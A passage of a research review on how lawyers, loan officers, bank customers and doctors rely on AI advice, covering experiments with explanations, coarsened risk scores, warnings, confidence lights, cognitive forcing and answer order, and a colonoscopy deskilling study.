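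These experiments include almost no practising lawyers. Worledge and colleagues mention one test, by Tan and colleagues (2025), in which four software lawyers used an LLM to check dataset licences. The lawyers saved substantial time, but the test didn't measure whether their accuracy changed. Laboratory experiments on court risk scores have also relied largely on lay people. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

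None of the experiments here gave practising lawyers or judges the same advice with and without an explanation, or planted errors in the advice to see whether they would notice. Law therefore has no counterpart to Dratsch's mammography study, and no good estimate of how often lawyers accept AI advice that misapplies a case.

The student trials are only a rough guide to that figure. A specialist may remember what a leading case decided and spot a wrong description, but in an unfamiliar area she has little more relevant knowledge than a student and probably less time. Experiments with written cases have also found that professional judges are susceptible to anchoring, so legal training doesn't remove the underlying weaknesses.

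Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by giving lawyers research memos containing some invented cases and some misapplied ones, showing half the lawyers the supporting passage beside each citation, and recording which cases they opened. The quoted passages should help lawyers notice when a case plainly doesn't support the memo's claim. They would help much less when a later court has overruled the case, because the quotation would still be accurate.

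## Experiments with lenders, investors and borrowers

Unlike a lawyer checking a citation, a loan officer can't look up the right answer. It takes months for her to learn which of her loans were mistakes, and she never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

### Two kinds of error in credit

A wrong approval, meaning a loan to someone who then defaults, mostly harms the lender. A wrong rejection, which turns away someone who would have repaid, mostly harms the applicant.

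Lending to someone who defaults rarely costs the lender the same amount as refusing someone who would have repaid. If a repaid loan earns £1,000 and a default loses £5,000, the lender breaks even when one loan in six defaults. It should then refuse anyone whose risk of default is above about 17%, including an applicant with a 20% risk, who would probably repay.

A falling default rate doesn't show that lending decisions have improved, because nobody sees whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose an officer approves 70 of 100 applicants and seven of them default. Of the 30 she refuses, 18 would have repaid. If she had been more cautious and also refused 20 of the 70 she approved, including five of those who defaulted, her default rate would have fallen from 10% (7 of 70) to 4% (2 of 50). But her errors, counting both defaults and refusals of people who would have repaid, would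 have risen from 25 to 35. At the costs above, the lender would have been £10,000 better off, while 15 more people who would have repaid would have gone without a loan.

Experimenters can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using old loans that borrowers have already repaid or defaulted on. But lenders had approved all of these loans, so they include few of the kinds of applicants lenders usually refuse.

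### Showing loan officers the algorithm's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) provides the best field evidence that explanations can help lenders. Loan evaluators made a first decision on each application, saw an algorithm's recommendation and then made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The final decisions were better than those of the evaluators alone or the algorithm alone.

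In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, one of the researchers, says that seeing the main factors behind a recommendation made evaluators' overrides more accurate but not substantially more frequent. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases.

If an algorithm is right on 90 of 100 applications and people override ten of its decisions, accuracy stays at 90% when five of the overrides correct mistakes, because the other five introduce new ones. Accuracy rises to 96% when eight of the ten correct mistakes.

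Lu attributes the better overrides to evaluators noticing when the algorithm's stated factors were inconsistent. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant although most of the factors it lists are in his favour. The evaluator can't verify that he will repay, but she can see that the reasons don't support the advice. Evaluators also overrode more often when their own judgement differed from the algorithm's, but these differences didn't improve the final decisions, and too much overriding made them worse.

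According to Lu, evaluators working with the algorithm made fewer wrong rejections without a significant rise in wrong approvals. He gives no figures for either error in the interview, and a lender would need them. At the costs in the earlier example, one extra default cancels the profit from approving five more good borrowers, so even a small rise in wrong approvals could matter.

Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, reports that disclosing the rationale made the collaboration more valuable when evaluators had rich information about the applicant, but less valuable when they had limited information. An evaluator with only a few facts may not be able to tell a real contradiction from an unusual but correct pattern. The experiment therefore provides little support for adding reasons to every credit score.

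#### How much information the evaluators needed

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a closely related experiment with a large Asian microloan company. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), some evaluators saw 12 standard items, such as income and payment history. Others saw a richer set with about 60 more items, including alcohol purchases, phone use and how often the applicant visited cinemas or hospitals.

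| Who made the decisions | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators with the larger file | 10.6% |
| AI alone with the larger file | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the larger file, AI advice and explanations | 3.1% |

Evaluators did not improve on the AI when they had only the larger file or only the explanations. When they had both, they connected the new details with others they had overlooked and corrected some of the AI's mistakes. They also reduced a gender bias that arose because the AI relied heavily on online gaming to judge creditworthiness, and men are more likely to play.

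Lu and Zhang report that the default rate fell from 5.2% to 3.1% and that predictions became more accurate. Evaluators could have lowered the default rate just by refusing more people, but the more accurate predictions make that less likely to be the whole explanation. Their experiment is not strong independent confirmation of *The Power of Disagreement*, because the designs are so similar and both researchers worked on both studies.

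Few lenders have a record of an applicant's trips to the cinema, but a loan officer may learn something useful by talking to the applicant or visiting the business. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a small-business lender's records and found that officers added more to profits when they collected and used more of this "soft" information. The study did not use random assignment.

Loan applications may become less useful to lenders as borrowers start using AI to write them. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* had 59 professional evaluators assess 1,000 microloan applications and varied the share written with an LLM's help from none to 75%. When the share was 15% to 30%, more qualified borrowers got loans and the default rate didn't change. When it was 60% to 75%, the applications were so alike that evaluators found them harder to tell apart and put in less effort, and the loan portfolio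 performed worse.

The form of the explanation may also matter. Evaluators could spot a contradiction because they could compare the algorithm's factors. If a bank asked an LLM to turn those factors into a persuasive paragraph, the LLM might hide the contradiction that would have alerted them. The evaluators had also made their own decision first, so the result may not apply to software that shows its recommendation from the start.

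### Giving loan officers less information

Loan officers can also make better decisions when they see less of what the AI calculated. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, replaced an exact risk score with a message that it was above or below a threshold.

Hiding the exact score can help someone who gives the AI's score too little weight. For example, a loan officer who earns the same bonus for every correct decision should approve anyone with a better than even chance of repaying. If she distrusts the AI, she might refuse an applicant with a score of 55%. If the display says only "above 50%", she can't distinguish him from applicants with scores of 80% or 95%, so she is more likely to approve him.

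Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the idea on 150 professional loan officers, underwriters and processors, who reviewed simplified versions of real applications. Participants earned 10 cents each time they approved a loan that had been repaid or refused one that had not. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's exact score, and three groups saw only whether the score was above or below a cutoff, which was 30%, 50% or 70% depending on the group.

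The 50% message worked best, as the theory had predicted. People who saw it were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score. Given the choice, more than half of participants preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI to the exact score.

This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because once the AI had scored an application, these specialists' own reading of it didn't help predict repayment any further. They would have done best by always following the AI, so a display that led them to follow it more was bound to improve accuracy. An officer who did have relevant information of her own would want to know whether a score was 51% or 95%, since her information could easily change the decision at 51% but not at 95%.

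The 50% threshold is also appropriate only if the two errors cost the same. If a repaid loan earns £1,000 and a default loses £5,000, the message should instead state whether the applicant's chance of repaying is above or below about 83%.

#### Tailoring the signal to each officer

The AI helped some specialists much more than others. Men and women were about equally accurate without it, but men's accuracy improved nearly four times as much when they used it, apparently because they were more willing to rely on it. Specialists with less industry experience also improved more.

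Dreyfuss and Hoong used past decisions to estimate which threshold would suit each specialist. Their statistical model would give about 45% of them a threshold other than 50%, and it predicts that this would raise accuracy by an average of 2.5 percentage points compared with using 50% for everyone. A lender would need to test the personalised signals on new decisions to see whether accuracy actually improves. It would also have to update them as officers' habits changed, or an officer who had learned to trust the AI might keep getting a signal chosen for someone who distrusted it.

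### Choosing not to see the reasons

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) let participants choose whether to see an explanation, whereas the researchers made that choice in the lending experiments above. Alex Chan, of Harvard Business School, recruited 2,512 people online, according to Recruiting News Network. They acted as loan officers for a private US lender and helped decide how to allocate real $10,000 loans. They could ask for an AI's prediction of default risk and, separately, for an explanation of it.

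When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. Some explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, and participants who saw this were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. An explanation could therefore cost participants money by making them unwilling to follow advice they expected to be profitable.

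Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance. The best evidence for this is that the avoidance faded when he described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. If people had avoided the explanations because reading them was tedious or difficult, removing the uncomfortable part should have made much less difference.

Someone who avoids an explanation for this reason may understand very well what it could contain, so a clearer chart or a training course would not make her want to see it. A lender could instead stop tying her pay so closely to repayment, or show the explanation by default. She might still ignore it, but she would find it harder to claim that she didn't know.

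In a second experiment by Chan, participants undervalued explanations that would have improved their decisions when combined with private information. Chan attributes this to a failure of contingent reasoning, meaning that participants did not work out in advance how each possible explanation would change what they should do.

Suppose a loan officer knows that 100 applicants have just started better jobs. The AI rates all of them as high risk, 50 because of their old employment records and 50 because of their debts. In the first group 45 would repay, but in the second only ten would. Without explanations, the best she can do is approve all 100 and be right about 55. With explanations, she can approve the first group and refuse the second, and be right about 45 + 40 = 85. The explanations help because she can see when her own information addresses the reason for a rating. She may miss this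 if she thinks only about the ratings, which the explanations don't change.

Chan's main experiment also shows a problem with scoring decisions by accuracy. An officer who overrides a correct prediction of default would normally count as relying too little on the AI. But she may have understood and believed the prediction, and overridden it because she objected to how the AI produced it. Her decision costs the lender money, but that doesn't mean she misjudged the advice.

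An explanation can lead people to object to a penalty only if it reveals that penalty. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, the AI's gender bias came through online gaming, so a list of its main factors could show "gaming" without mentioning gender. A loan officer might accept gaming as an ordinary financial signal. Hiding demographic details made Chan's participants more willing to look at explanations, but it also removed the information that had led them to object.

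Chan's participants were recruited online, whereas professional loan officers face legal duties and supervision that could make them look more often or give them more reason to avoid looking. The result is so far better evidence that the motive exists than of how common it is in banks.

### Bank customers and advice from a banker using AI

Customers also decide whether to act on advice, and their decision may depend on who delivers it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering customers personal loans as an investment.

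The researchers first had 27 experienced bankers assess ten loans each, before and after seeing an AI's risk rating. Seeing the ratings moved the bankers' assessments closer to the AI's, but their final recommendations still differed from its own 30% of the time. These final recommendations were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

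Yang and colleagues then gave advice on ten loans to customers visiting two branches. Each customer had €100 to invest or keep for each loan, and decided once before the advice and once after it. The researchers later paid some customers, chosen by lottery, according to one of their decisions. The final analysis covered 130 customers, who received one of three kinds of advice:

- Advice from the AI alone.
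- Advice from a banker working with the AI.
- The same advice from a banker working with the AI, but described as the banker's own.

The AI and the bankers gave identical advice on four of the ten loans. On those four, customers' final decisions matched the advice 79.2% of the time when it came from a banker working with the AI, compared with 68.3% when it came from the AI alone. In an analysis of all ten loans, the banker's involvement also increased reliance on the advice, especially for riskier investments.

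Customers seemed to follow the advice more when a banker was involved mainly because they felt more emotional trust, not because the advice was better. They followed the banker about equally often whether or not they knew she had used AI, so they apparently didn't value the combination more than the banker alone. In a follow-up online experiment, Yang and colleagues found no evidence that people followed the advice more because they thought it was more accurate.

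The extra reliance left customers better off in this experiment because the advice was usually right. The AI and the bankers working with it each made the right recommendation on seven of the ten loans. They differed on two loans, with the bankers correcting one of the AI's errors and introducing one of their own.

The same effect would hurt customers if the advice were poor. If customers follow an extra 10.9% of recommendations regardless of quality, and 70% are right, their accuracy rises by 0.109 × (0.7 − 0.3), or about 4.4 percentage points. If only 30% are right, their accuracy falls by the same amount. Adding a banker may therefore make customers more likely to accept the AI's errors, even when the banker doesn't catch any additional ones.

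The descriptions of the advisers differed in more than the banker's involvement. For example, the researchers told customers how accurate the AI was, but not how accurate the banker was on her own. The online experiment reduced these differences and found consistent results.

### Borrowers looking for mistakes

Loan applicants can notice some errors that a lender would miss. A loan officer may not know that the income on file is wrong, for example, but the applicant could recognize the error if an explanation included the income figure that the lender's system relied on.

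The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested whether explanations help in this way. Its *Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes an online experiment comparing different kinds of explanation for credit decisions made with an algorithm's help. Participants had to judge whether a decision was wrong. Some errors came from incorrect data and others from flaws in the algorithm's logic.

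According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by an Australian finance-industry body, explanations that listed the data the algorithm had used made it harder for people to spot incorrect data but helped them challenge flawed logic.

It is surprising that a list of the data should hide a mistake in the data. A single wrong figure may be easy to overlook among many correct ones. Flawed logic may stand out more in a list, because a reader can object to an inappropriate factor without checking any figures. If so, a lender could help applicants more by asking them to confirm each important figure than by giving them a longer list.

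People also liked having more information. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that the extra information made participants more confident in their ability to disagree with the algorithm. For people looking for wrong data, the list therefore seems to have raised confidence while making the task harder. A lender that surveyed customers about its explanations but didn't test whether they could find a mistake could easily choose the wrong explanation.

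People's starting accuracy limits how much an explanation can improve their judgements. In a pre-test reported in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), 87.5% of judgements were correct. The FCA expected the main experiment to be harder, but if people can already spot most errors, an explanation could lower their accuracy by more than it could raise it. Real credit files are longer and messier, so borrowers may make more mistakes and have more to gain from a well-designed explanation.

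Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that people who were told an incorrect algorithmic score about themselves shifted their behaviour towards it. If borrowers respond the same way, someone who is wrongly given a poor score and doesn't notice the error could become more likely to miss payments, and the lender would then take any missed payments as evidence that the score was right.

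## Tests of warnings, confidence displays and required first answers

Designers can also change how people receive the advice without changing the explanation. They can add a warning, show how likely each answer is to be wrong, make people wait or give their own answer first, or withhold the recommendation altogether. Employers and courts can change what people gain or lose by checking. Any of these measures might lead people to reject more wrong advice, but might also lead them to reject more right advice or take longer over each decision.

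### Warnings that never change

A chatbot shows the same reminder to check important information under every answer, so the reminder can't help a lawyer decide which of ten memos to check. It can only make her check more often overall. There is little sign that it would, since the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no significant difference to the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

Even if a general warning increases checking, much of the extra effort is wasted. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 scans, and a warning leads a radiologist to re-examine 200 of them. If she can't tell which advice is likely to be wrong, she will re-examine about ten of the 50 errors and leave the other 40 unchecked.

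Repetition can also weaken a warning. If most drug-interaction alerts in prescribing software concern trivial or familiar risks, doctors get used to dismissing them and may dismiss a serious one out of habit, a problem known as alert fatigue. The medical students in Lyell's prescribing experiment often acted on false alarms, but they used the software for only one session. A doctor who has closed thousands of pointless alerts may respond very differently.

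A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors have alert fatigue. If a doctor gets 50 alerts in a shift and only two flag dangerous prescriptions, she should override the other 48, a rate of 96%. A tired colleague who closes all 50 without reading them has a similar rate, 100%, but misses both dangerous prescriptions. To tell the two doctors apart, a hospital would have to check which alerts each one overrode. Removing pointless alerts would probably help more than making every alert harder to close.

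### Signals about the particular case

A confidence score can direct attention to doubtful cases if it is lower when the AI is wrong. That isn't always true of chatbots, as the confidently wrong verdicts on Indian contract law showed. People also have to use the score well. In Bansal's experiment, a display that changed when the AI was unsure didn't significantly improve participants' decisions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed some participants the AI's confidence when it was unsure, together with an explanation. These participants did not perform significantly differently from those who saw only the explanation.

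The most encouraging result comes from a trial with doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 physicians trained in using AI to assess six written cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

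The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains how the light was to work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software would average the three ratings:

- Red: the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- Orange: the average is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green: all three models are 100% confident.

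The light therefore gives physicians new information about the answer, drawn from a panel of other AI models. A physician could raise her score by distrusting red recommendations and accepting green ones, without thinking any harder about the patient. The result doesn't show that warnings alone work. The same group saw both the benchmark accuracy and the light, so the result also can't show how much each contributed. A third group with a fixed warning on every case would help separate the effect of being warned from the effect of learning which answers were doubtful.

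The average also combines cases with flawed and sound recommendations. If the additions made no difference on the three sound recommendations, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. But a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the sound ones would produce almost the same average. A hospital whose AI is usually right would need to know which happened, because most of its cases would resemble the sound ones.

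#### When the light is wrong

A warning light that misses an error could be worse than no light, because the doctor may take the lack of a warning as a reason not to check. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and a doctor who checks every recommendation moderately carefully catches 50 of the errors. After the hospital adds a light, she concentrates on the cases marked red. She now catches 80% of the errors in those cases but only 10% of the rest.

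| Errors marked red | Caught among red cases | Caught among other cases | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 64 | 2 | 66 |
| 40 of 100 | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| No light | | | 50 |

With these numbers, she catches more errors with the light than without it only if it marks more than about 57 of the 100. It also has to leave most right answers unmarked, or she will waste time on them and wrongly overturn some.

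Using planted errors probably made the light look more effective than it would be in practice. One of the three rating models, GPT-5.1, was also the adviser. In the trial, it rated text that the researchers had altered, so it could give the alterations a low rating. In ordinary use, it would be rating its own mistakes, which it would be more likely to rate as correct, and the other two models might make the same mistakes. A better test would use errors that ChatGPT made on its own and compare cases where the light caught them with cases where it didn't.

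The colour rule could also cause alert fatigue. Green requires complete confidence from all three models, so a single rating of 95% turns a correct recommendation orange. Doctors who see orange on most correct recommendations may soon treat it as normal.

A designer could also hide the recommendation when the AI is likely to be wrong. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people always saw an explanation but saw the recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right. These participants relied less on wrong advice. This design has the same weakness as the light because it depends on predicting which answers are wrong.

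### Making people think before they accept

Designers can use cognitive forcing without predicting where the AI will fail. Doctors and pilots use versions of it, such as checklists and a pause to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it on AI advice with 199 crowd workers, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

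The researchers tested three ways of making people think:

- People had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion.
- People had to answer before they saw the suggestion, and could then change their answer.
- People had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The researchers reported the figures for all questions and for those where the AI was wrong. The middle row is calculated by subtraction from those figures, so it is approximate.

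| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. It also seems to have lowered their accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the loss nearly cancelled the gain and overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Even with forcing, people did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI.

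Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that improve appropriate reliance. Judging by Buçinca's experiment, whether forcing helps depends on how accurate the AI is. If people always responded as they did there, forcing would make their decisions less accurate with any AI that was right more than roughly 80% of the time. A hospital might accept that if forcing prevented missed cancers and introduced unnecessary second scans, but it would do more harm than good if both kinds of error were equally serious.

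The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a required first answer, the most demanding of them, to a button or a delay.

#### How much people disliked it

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, though the average differences were modest. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness to use the system often was 3.78 without forcing and 3.62 with it, and trust was 3.91 and 3.72. Neither difference was statistically significant. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but not as more mentally demanding.

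The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Effective designs may be unpleasant, or people who hadn't noticed the AI's mistakes may have had no reason to dislike it. Either way, a hospital that chose its software by asking doctors which version they liked most could pick the one that left the most errors uncorrected.

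The researchers also looked at whether forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. Only the first group improved significantly when the AI was wrong on the harder measure, which required both the right ingredient and its best replacement. But accuracy at identifying the ingredient alone rose from 8% to 29% in that group and from 9% to 26% among the rest, a much smaller difference between the groups than the headline finding suggests.

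#### Later tests of forcing

Forcing has not worked everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a test in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. This report is second-hand, but a plausible explanation is that anyone who looked again at the photograph in the meal task could see the bread the AI had missed, while thinking longer about whether a patient will become violent may not reveal any new evidence.

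The same paper cites an experiment in which people saw only part of the AI's solution and had to work out the rest. These people accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw no explanation, but more than those who saw the whole solution. So holding back part of a solution to make people think can be counterproductive when the complete solution is easy to check.

Designers could interrupt users only when a pause is most likely to help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a forced pause that appeared only when users reported high trust in the AI. It reduced overreliance and improved final accuracy on a question-answering task, which Buçinca's constant forcing had not done. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message for users with low trust didn't stop them rejecting correct advice. This makes sense if a pause mainly gives people time to doubt. A clinic would need a way to measure trust, though,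 and doctors would soon tire of rating it before every case.

### Who should go first

In a trial with practising doctors, those who saw the AI's opinion first did at least as well as those who answered first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise both.

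In the AI-first group, 27 doctors could use the AI from the start. In the human-first group, 43 doctors answered with ordinary resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and revised them if they wished. The average scores were:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Human-first with AI | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI-first group's three-point advantage could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference (1.1 to 16).

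The AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the researchers didn't put errors into its answers, so anything that made doctors adopt more of its advice was likely to help. The result doesn't show that AI-first is safer, and the apparent increase in deference in the dermatology study doesn't show that human-first is more accurate. A trial would have to vary both the order and the accuracy of the advice to show when each order works better.

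The trial's human-first group gives some idea of the harm, because each doctor's first answer can be compared with the revised one. After the doctors consulted the AI, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Most of the falls were one point out of four. Some of the rises may have come from reconsidering the case rather than from the AI, because no group revised its answers without the AI.

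Doctors who answered first spent an average of 688 seconds on a case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and became significant. At that rate, a doctor seeing 20 patients would lose about half an hour. Doctors will probably object that they don't have the time, a concern reflected in the title of a 2023 study of ophthalmologists' views on reducing anchoring, *If I Had All the Time in the World*.

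#### The doctor can also anchor the AI

In this trial, requiring the doctor to answer first often failed to produce the intended two independent opinions, because the AI could see what the doctor had written. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. The list that the AI was meant to produce independently included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of human-first cases, but in only 3% of AI-first cases. The researchers had instructed the AI to disregard the doctor's answers.

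If a doctor tells the AI that she suspects pneumonia, it may list pneumonia partly because she suggested it. She could then mistake the agreement for independent confirmation, making a wrong first guess harder to correct. Hospitals could largely avoid this by recording the doctor's answer separately and sending the AI only the facts of the case. The software could compare the two answers afterwards. A doctor using an ordinary chatbot can leave her suspected diagnosis out of her first message.

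The doctors could still catch some errors by checking the AI's statements against the case. The AI told one doctor in the AI-first group that a patient had a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The doctor objected and the AI corrected itself. A wrong judgement about which disease best fits the symptoms would have been much harder to spot.

### Evidence without a recommendation

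Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposes a more radical change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He argues that decision aids should help people test their own hypotheses instead of recommending an answer and giving reasons for it, an approach he calls evaluative AI. The software may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the user decides which to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each one.

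A doctor who suspects pneumonia, for example, could ask the AI what in the scan and the notes supports that diagnosis and what counts against it, then ask the same about heart failure. She would see the evidence against her favoured diagnosis before settling on it, whereas an ordinary recommendation shows her one answer and the reasons to accept it.

Two experiments have tested versions of this idea, with conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared an AI that gave evidence for and against each option with one that gave recommendations and one that gave only explanations. People who saw the evidence for and against made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI, but they rejected correct advice slightly more often than people who saw recommendations. According to Kornowicz, the task was to classify house prices as low, medium or high from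 six features, and seeing the evidence didn't slow people down.

Kornowicz found no such improvement. Lay participants saw 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that the person earned more than the median income. The score for each estimate was its squared distance from the truth, and lower scores earned a larger bonus. An answer of 80% scored 0.04 if the person did earn more than the median and 0.64 if not. Always answering 50% scored 0.25 and earned no bonus, while a perfect set of answers earned £6.

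Kornowicz compared five groups. One had no AI, and the others got a recommendation, all the evidence, both, or two buttons that revealed the evidence for and against. The buttons came closest to Miller's proposal, but people who had them didn't make significantly better estimates. Participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

The results may differ because Kornowicz's participants had to do more work. They had to ask for the evidence and then make sense of up to 20 factors, whereas Le's participants saw some evidence by default. Kornowicz's experiment also collected only four estimates per person, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But if people won't press a button to see evidence when money depends on their answer, a busy loan officer may not either. Removing the recommendation stops people from simply following it, but doesn't give them more time for the evidence or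 more interest in it.

Evidence on both sides isn't necessarily neutral. In Kornowicz's experiment, the same model that would have made the recommendation supplied the evidence, with a bar showing the weight of each fact. People could therefore work out the AI's answer from the bars and follow it without being shown it. A doctor who chooses which hypotheses to examine may also miss the right one, and would then be no better off than if the AI had omitted it.

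Neither test involved professionals. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, describe a study in progress with medical students and clinicians. Participants diagnose five cases with a single recommendation, then five with two competing diagnoses and a persuasive argument for each. The comparison may show whether opposing arguments help clinicians or only give them two polished answers to choose between. But everyone does the single-recommendation cases first, and Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of practice could be mistaken for an effect of the opposing arguments. Offering alternatives also doesn't ensure that people weigh them, since radiologists in the trial that gave them a ranked list of diagnoses often followed a wrong first entry.

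Withholding the AI's recommendation may still help people learn, which could matter more for a trainee radiologist than immediate accuracy. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites an experiment on nutrition decisions in which people learned more when they saw explanations without recommendations than when they had no AI. People who decided first and then saw a recommendation showed no learning gains, which suggests that requiring a first answer doesn't by itself preserve or build skill.

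### Changing who gets the blame

All of these designs require effort, which people may make only if it benefits them. A larger bonus made crowd workers check mazes more carefully. Pilots who felt accountable for their use of automation checked it more often, although holding pilots accountable in an experiment had no significant effect. Fear of being found at fault after an error gives professionals a further incentive.

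In a 2026 study, 282 mock jurors judged radiologists who had used AI. About 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. Jurors may see the earlier reading as proof that the radiologist made an independent judgement.

If real juries react in the same way, radiologists have a legal reason to accept a human-first procedure that they would otherwise resent for the time it takes. Insurers and hospital lawyers might require it even if it didn't make diagnoses more accurate. In Pesapane's mammography study, altered AI ratings misled radiologists about equally often whether they read the scan before or after seeing the rating, so an extra reading could reduce a radiologist's legal risk without making patients safer. A radiologist could also meet the requirement by glancing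 at the scan and recording a provisional answer that she expects the AI to correct.

The record of a clinician's first answer could also count against her. If she writes down the right diagnosis and then switches to the AI's wrong one, the patient's lawyer will have evidence that she had it right before she saw the AI's advice.

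## Records from hospitals, courts and lenders that use AI

Records of real use can show outcomes that experiments cannot, such as whether a missed cancer turned up later or whether a borrower repaid. They rarely show what the same doctor, judge or loan officer would have decided without the AI. Researchers therefore need something else to compare against, such as an earlier period, a randomly chosen group, or an estimate of what would have happened if everyone had followed the AI, and how much a study can show depends mostly on which comparison it uses.

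### Colonoscopy without AI, after working with it

Doctors who work with AI every day may get worse at working without it, as Bainbridge argued about the operators of automated plants. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this happened at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. It ran only on some days, so the same 19 doctors kept doing some procedures without it.

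The researchers compared 795 unaided procedures from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 points).

The fall in adenoma detection may have had causes other than the software, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to treat patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have hurried. The records don't include how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the procedure was unknown for 37% of patients.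 The two centres with the highest starting detection rates also had the largest falls, which would be expected if those starting rates were high by chance. Comparing these centres with similar ones that didn't use AI over the same months would have shown how much of the fall had other causes.

With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. The simplest explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the AI made up for only part of the doctors' decline. If they are right, some trials have exaggerated the software's benefit. A trial comparing the later rates with and without AI, 25.3% and 22.4%, would report a gain of about three points, even though the rate was 28.4% before the doctors started using AI.

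Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have paid less attention rather than lost skill. They had 27.6 years' experience on average and still did almost half their procedures unaided, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to spot an adenoma. Paying less attention is closer to complacency than to "deskilling" and should be easier to reverse. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that there is no established remedy for deskilling.

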